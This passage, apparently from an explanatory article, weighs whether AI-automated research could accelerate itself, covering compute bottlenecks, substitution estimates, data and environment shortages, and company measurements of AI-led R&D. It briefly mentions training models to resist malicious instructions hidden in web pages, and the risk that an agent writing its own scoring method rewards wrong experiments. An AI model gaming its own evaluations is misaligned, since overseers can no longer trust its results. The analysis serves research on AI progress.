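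A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter, and that more efficient algorithms don't increase the number of these experiments, because companies use the efficiency to build larger models. Davidson replies that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though the number of these experiments fell, as the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips.

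That reply is a good one, but larger training runs may themselves have helped algorithms improve. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite estimates that better algorithms for the first stage of training cut the compute needed by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models, but only 1.5 for small ones. As an extreme case, they consider a model in which capability C depends on algorithms A and training compute T like this:

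$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

If T is 100, improving A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but improving it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. If a company's AI researchers found much better algorithms, the company would then have to wait for more chips to benefit from them.

The ceilings in the table also assume that labour and compute count equally today. With ρ at −0.2, the ceiling is 32 if compute has a weight of 50%, about 3 if its weight is 80%, and 3,125 if its weight is 20%. So knowing ρ exactly wouldn't be enough to tell how far progress could accelerate. Davidson gives a wide range, 10–40%, for the chance that software could improve at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

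An episode at OpenAI suggests that its researchers could use more chips than they have. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and within a week the compute going to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training work it analysed. Other models took up about 85% of the freed compute, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The episode does not show how much more research extra labour could get out of the available compute.

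### Opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure directly how easily compute and labour can replace each other in AI research. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. If compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace labour with compute should buy much more compute per employee. The strength of this response is the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). The two inputs are substitutes if it is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case the amount of compute caps research output.

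Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 2.58 when they counted raw compute, which makes the two strong substitutes. The estimate fell to −0.10 when they instead counted experiments the size of the largest models. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make labour and experiments perfect complements.

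A simplified example shows how both can happen. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, the largest models grow to need 100 times as much of it, and a company buys 100 times as much compute per employee. The elasticity measured in compute is 2, because compute per employee rose a hundredfold while its relative price fell tenfold. But a full-sized experiment now costs ten times as much relative to wages, and the company can run the same number per employee as before, so the elasticity measured in experiments is 0.

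In Whitfill and Wu's model, the choice between these measures determines whether software alone could cause explosive growth. If labour and experiments are complements, growth becomes explosive only if software would improve at an accelerating rate even with a constant number of human researchers, which they consider implausible. Learning as much from tests a thousandth of the size wouldn't change this if that fraction stayed the same, because researchers would have 1,000 times as many experiments but the number would still be fixed. Davidson's case therefore needs AI researchers to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

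Neither estimate is strong enough to settle the dispute. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption keeps the number of full-sized experiments constant, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate by Epoch AI that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. They suggest a better test, in which a company gives its teams random amounts of labour and compute and measures their progress. Because this would be expensive, they also propose asking research managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

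### Data and places to practise

More chips don't help much with a skill that a model can't practise. Training a language model by reinforcement learning requires environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and a way to score them. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a July 2026 article in Transformer, reports the argument that a shortage of environments and data will slow automated research.

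Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, told Transformer that AI research involves many skills that people learn only on the job, such as running huge computer clusters and judging which ideas are worth pursuing. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads, and some depends on studies that nobody has done yet. Reed expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, the first months of recordings would fail as training data. Developers would then have to learn how to use this new kind of data.

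Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for leading AI companies. He said the work depends heavily on scarce experts. To train models to resist malicious instructions hidden in web pages or documents, for example, his company needs people who are very good at attacking AI systems.

Davidson replied that people learn from far less data than today's models, so a more efficient learning method must be possible, and AI researchers might find it quickly. A model that could pick up new digital skills this way might need only a few real examples to learn physical ones. AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and he expects the market to overcome shortages.

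Efficient learning wouldn't supply missing data, so Reed's objection remains strong for chip factories and long-term management. It is weaker for everyday AI research, because AI companies can record what their researchers try, which code they run and how each experiment turns out.

### Can agents build their own environments?

Agents can build their own environments when something outside the model can check the results, as with the formal proofs and planted bugs described earlier. A script can also check the results of many AI research tasks, for example by timing code or measuring a trained model's error.

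The difficulty starts when an agent also has to write the scoring method. If it wrongly believes that a certain kind of experiment is convincing, it may write a test that rewards such experiments, and the next model will learn the same mistake. Work on the generation–verification gap showed that a model can benefit from checking its own work only where it judges better than it writes. Models also needed a lot of human guidance to plant useful bugs, even though the tests already existed. McIntyre warned that making environments too quickly would "just produce slop", though he thinks this could change.

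Cunningham and colleagues note that developers are only beginning to learn how to build good environments and that AI systems could help design better ones. AI systems will therefore probably produce more and more of the environments for code and mathematics, while experts keep writing or checking those for work that is hard to score.

### Lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects models to become central to building their successors without causing a runaway acceleration. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he argues that each round loses some of its potential gain to friction, so that progress will look closer to a straight line than to an exponential curve. He gives three main reasons:

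- **Automated research is too narrow.** Agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's error on a test set. The best researchers make many ideas work together without damaging anything else. In his estimate, over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1–3% of performance.
- **Extra agents help less and less.** A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents working at once. Some can make use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks every day. Copies of a model also tend to have similar ideas.
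- **People still control the resources.** A company won't give its agents billions of dollars' worth of compute without a human decision, and its teams compete for the same chips.

Lambert illustrates the second point with Amdahl's law, a formula from computing. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

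Making half of the work 50 times as fast, for example, doesn't quite double the overall speed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how AI wrote so much code at the company that human review became a bottleneck.

Anthropic nevertheless draws a more optimistic conclusion. It argues that setting the direction is only a single-digit percentage of the work, so people who concentrate on that can steer far more research than before. If the figure is 5%, making everything else 50 times as fast would make the whole about 14 times as fast. But this calculation covers only labour, and a nine-day experiment would still take nine days unless agents found a way to shorten it or do without it.

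A reader of Lambert's essay replied that future models could generate an almost endless supply of useful mathematical data. This addresses the worry about data better than it addresses Lambert's doubt that agents can decide which of many goals to pursue. Evidence that models are taking over those decisions as well would be the strongest answer to him. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a model of automated research from October 2026, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks as AI improves, but the model leaves out the compute needed for experiments.

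### Speed on tasks with a clear score

The largest measured gains come from tasks where a program can score the result. With each model release, Anthropic gives the new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

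Anthropic warns that the figure of 52 depends on how inefficient the starting code was and doesn't mean real training would run 52 times as fast. If code already uses half of a chip's capacity, no rewriting can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. The comparison between models and people is still informative because they all started from the same code.

Anthropic also gave a team of agents the open research question of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents designed their own experiments and reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute.

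This is closer to real research than speeding up code, but people still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' result also didn't carry over cleanly to Anthropic's full-sized models, which shows why success in a small experiment may not mean much for the next generation. Cunningham and colleagues report similarly uneven results in what AI companies publish about their models. On optimisation problems, the models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours, but they solved few complex debugging problems.

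### Research as a whole

Measuring research as a whole is much harder, because no program can score it. Anthropic tried to test research judgement with 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn while working with Claude. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

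Anthropic had selected moments when the researchers did badly. In a second set of 127 moments when the researchers had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So the models often had a better idea after a researcher's mistake, but their judgement was not better overall.

In a March 2026 poll of 130 members of Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has also found that people struggle to estimate such effects. METR raised this problem in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an earlier Anthropic report, but also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that research could speed up a lot before AI fully automates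 it.

Anthropic says Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the figure comes from an index of AI involvement that runs from level 0 (none) to level 5 (no human in the loop). At level 3, AI does large chunks of the work under close direction. AI "leads" at level 4, where it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none had reached level 5.

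Anthropic rated the work using internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The index has an advantage over a single coding task because it covers a wide range of research work. But it measures who does the work, not how fast the field advances, and a company could automate many tasks without removing the bottleneck.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built what it calls an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that does clearly specified research jobs while people direct it, and some of these jobs would keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days. In mid-August, its agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures the work people hand to agents, not how many researchers agents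 can replace.

OpenAI reports that the agents' success rates generally rose between January and July. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Researchers also ran more experiments than ever, though partly because OpenAI had more compute. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. These figures don't show whether other experts would accept the finished research.

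### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues combined several of these measurements to ask whether AI progress could now keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and in their model it requires

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

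The first term compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency, g_A, with the growth of research effort, g_R. Using data mostly from before 2025, they assume that both triple every year, which makes this term 1. The last term, which they estimate at 6.5, is the number of points a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient.

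The middle term is how much one extra point on the index raises research effort. It has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%, for efficiency growth to speed up. At that level, a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds enough points to raise research effort by roughly the same factor, which is just enough to keep efficiency growing at the same rate.

They estimate that each point actually raised researchers' productivity by about 9%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and the estimate assumes that AI gave researchers no benefit at the start of that period and made them four times as productive by the end. Productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold over that period to reach the threshold.

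This estimate is sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold. If research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. But the fourfold gain is probably too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would put the figure at only 2–4% per point. Extra productivity on human tasks also raises total research output by a smaller percentage, because experiments need compute too.

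Cunningham and colleagues think the return to better models has been rising, so the loop could become self-sustaining even if it isn't now. They think this is more likely in the near term for narrow abilities, such as optimising code, than for broad ones. Progress in algorithms could then accelerate without AI's usefulness in most of the economy accelerating too, because tasks that are hard to check might still depend on scarce data and on experience that takes a long time to gather.
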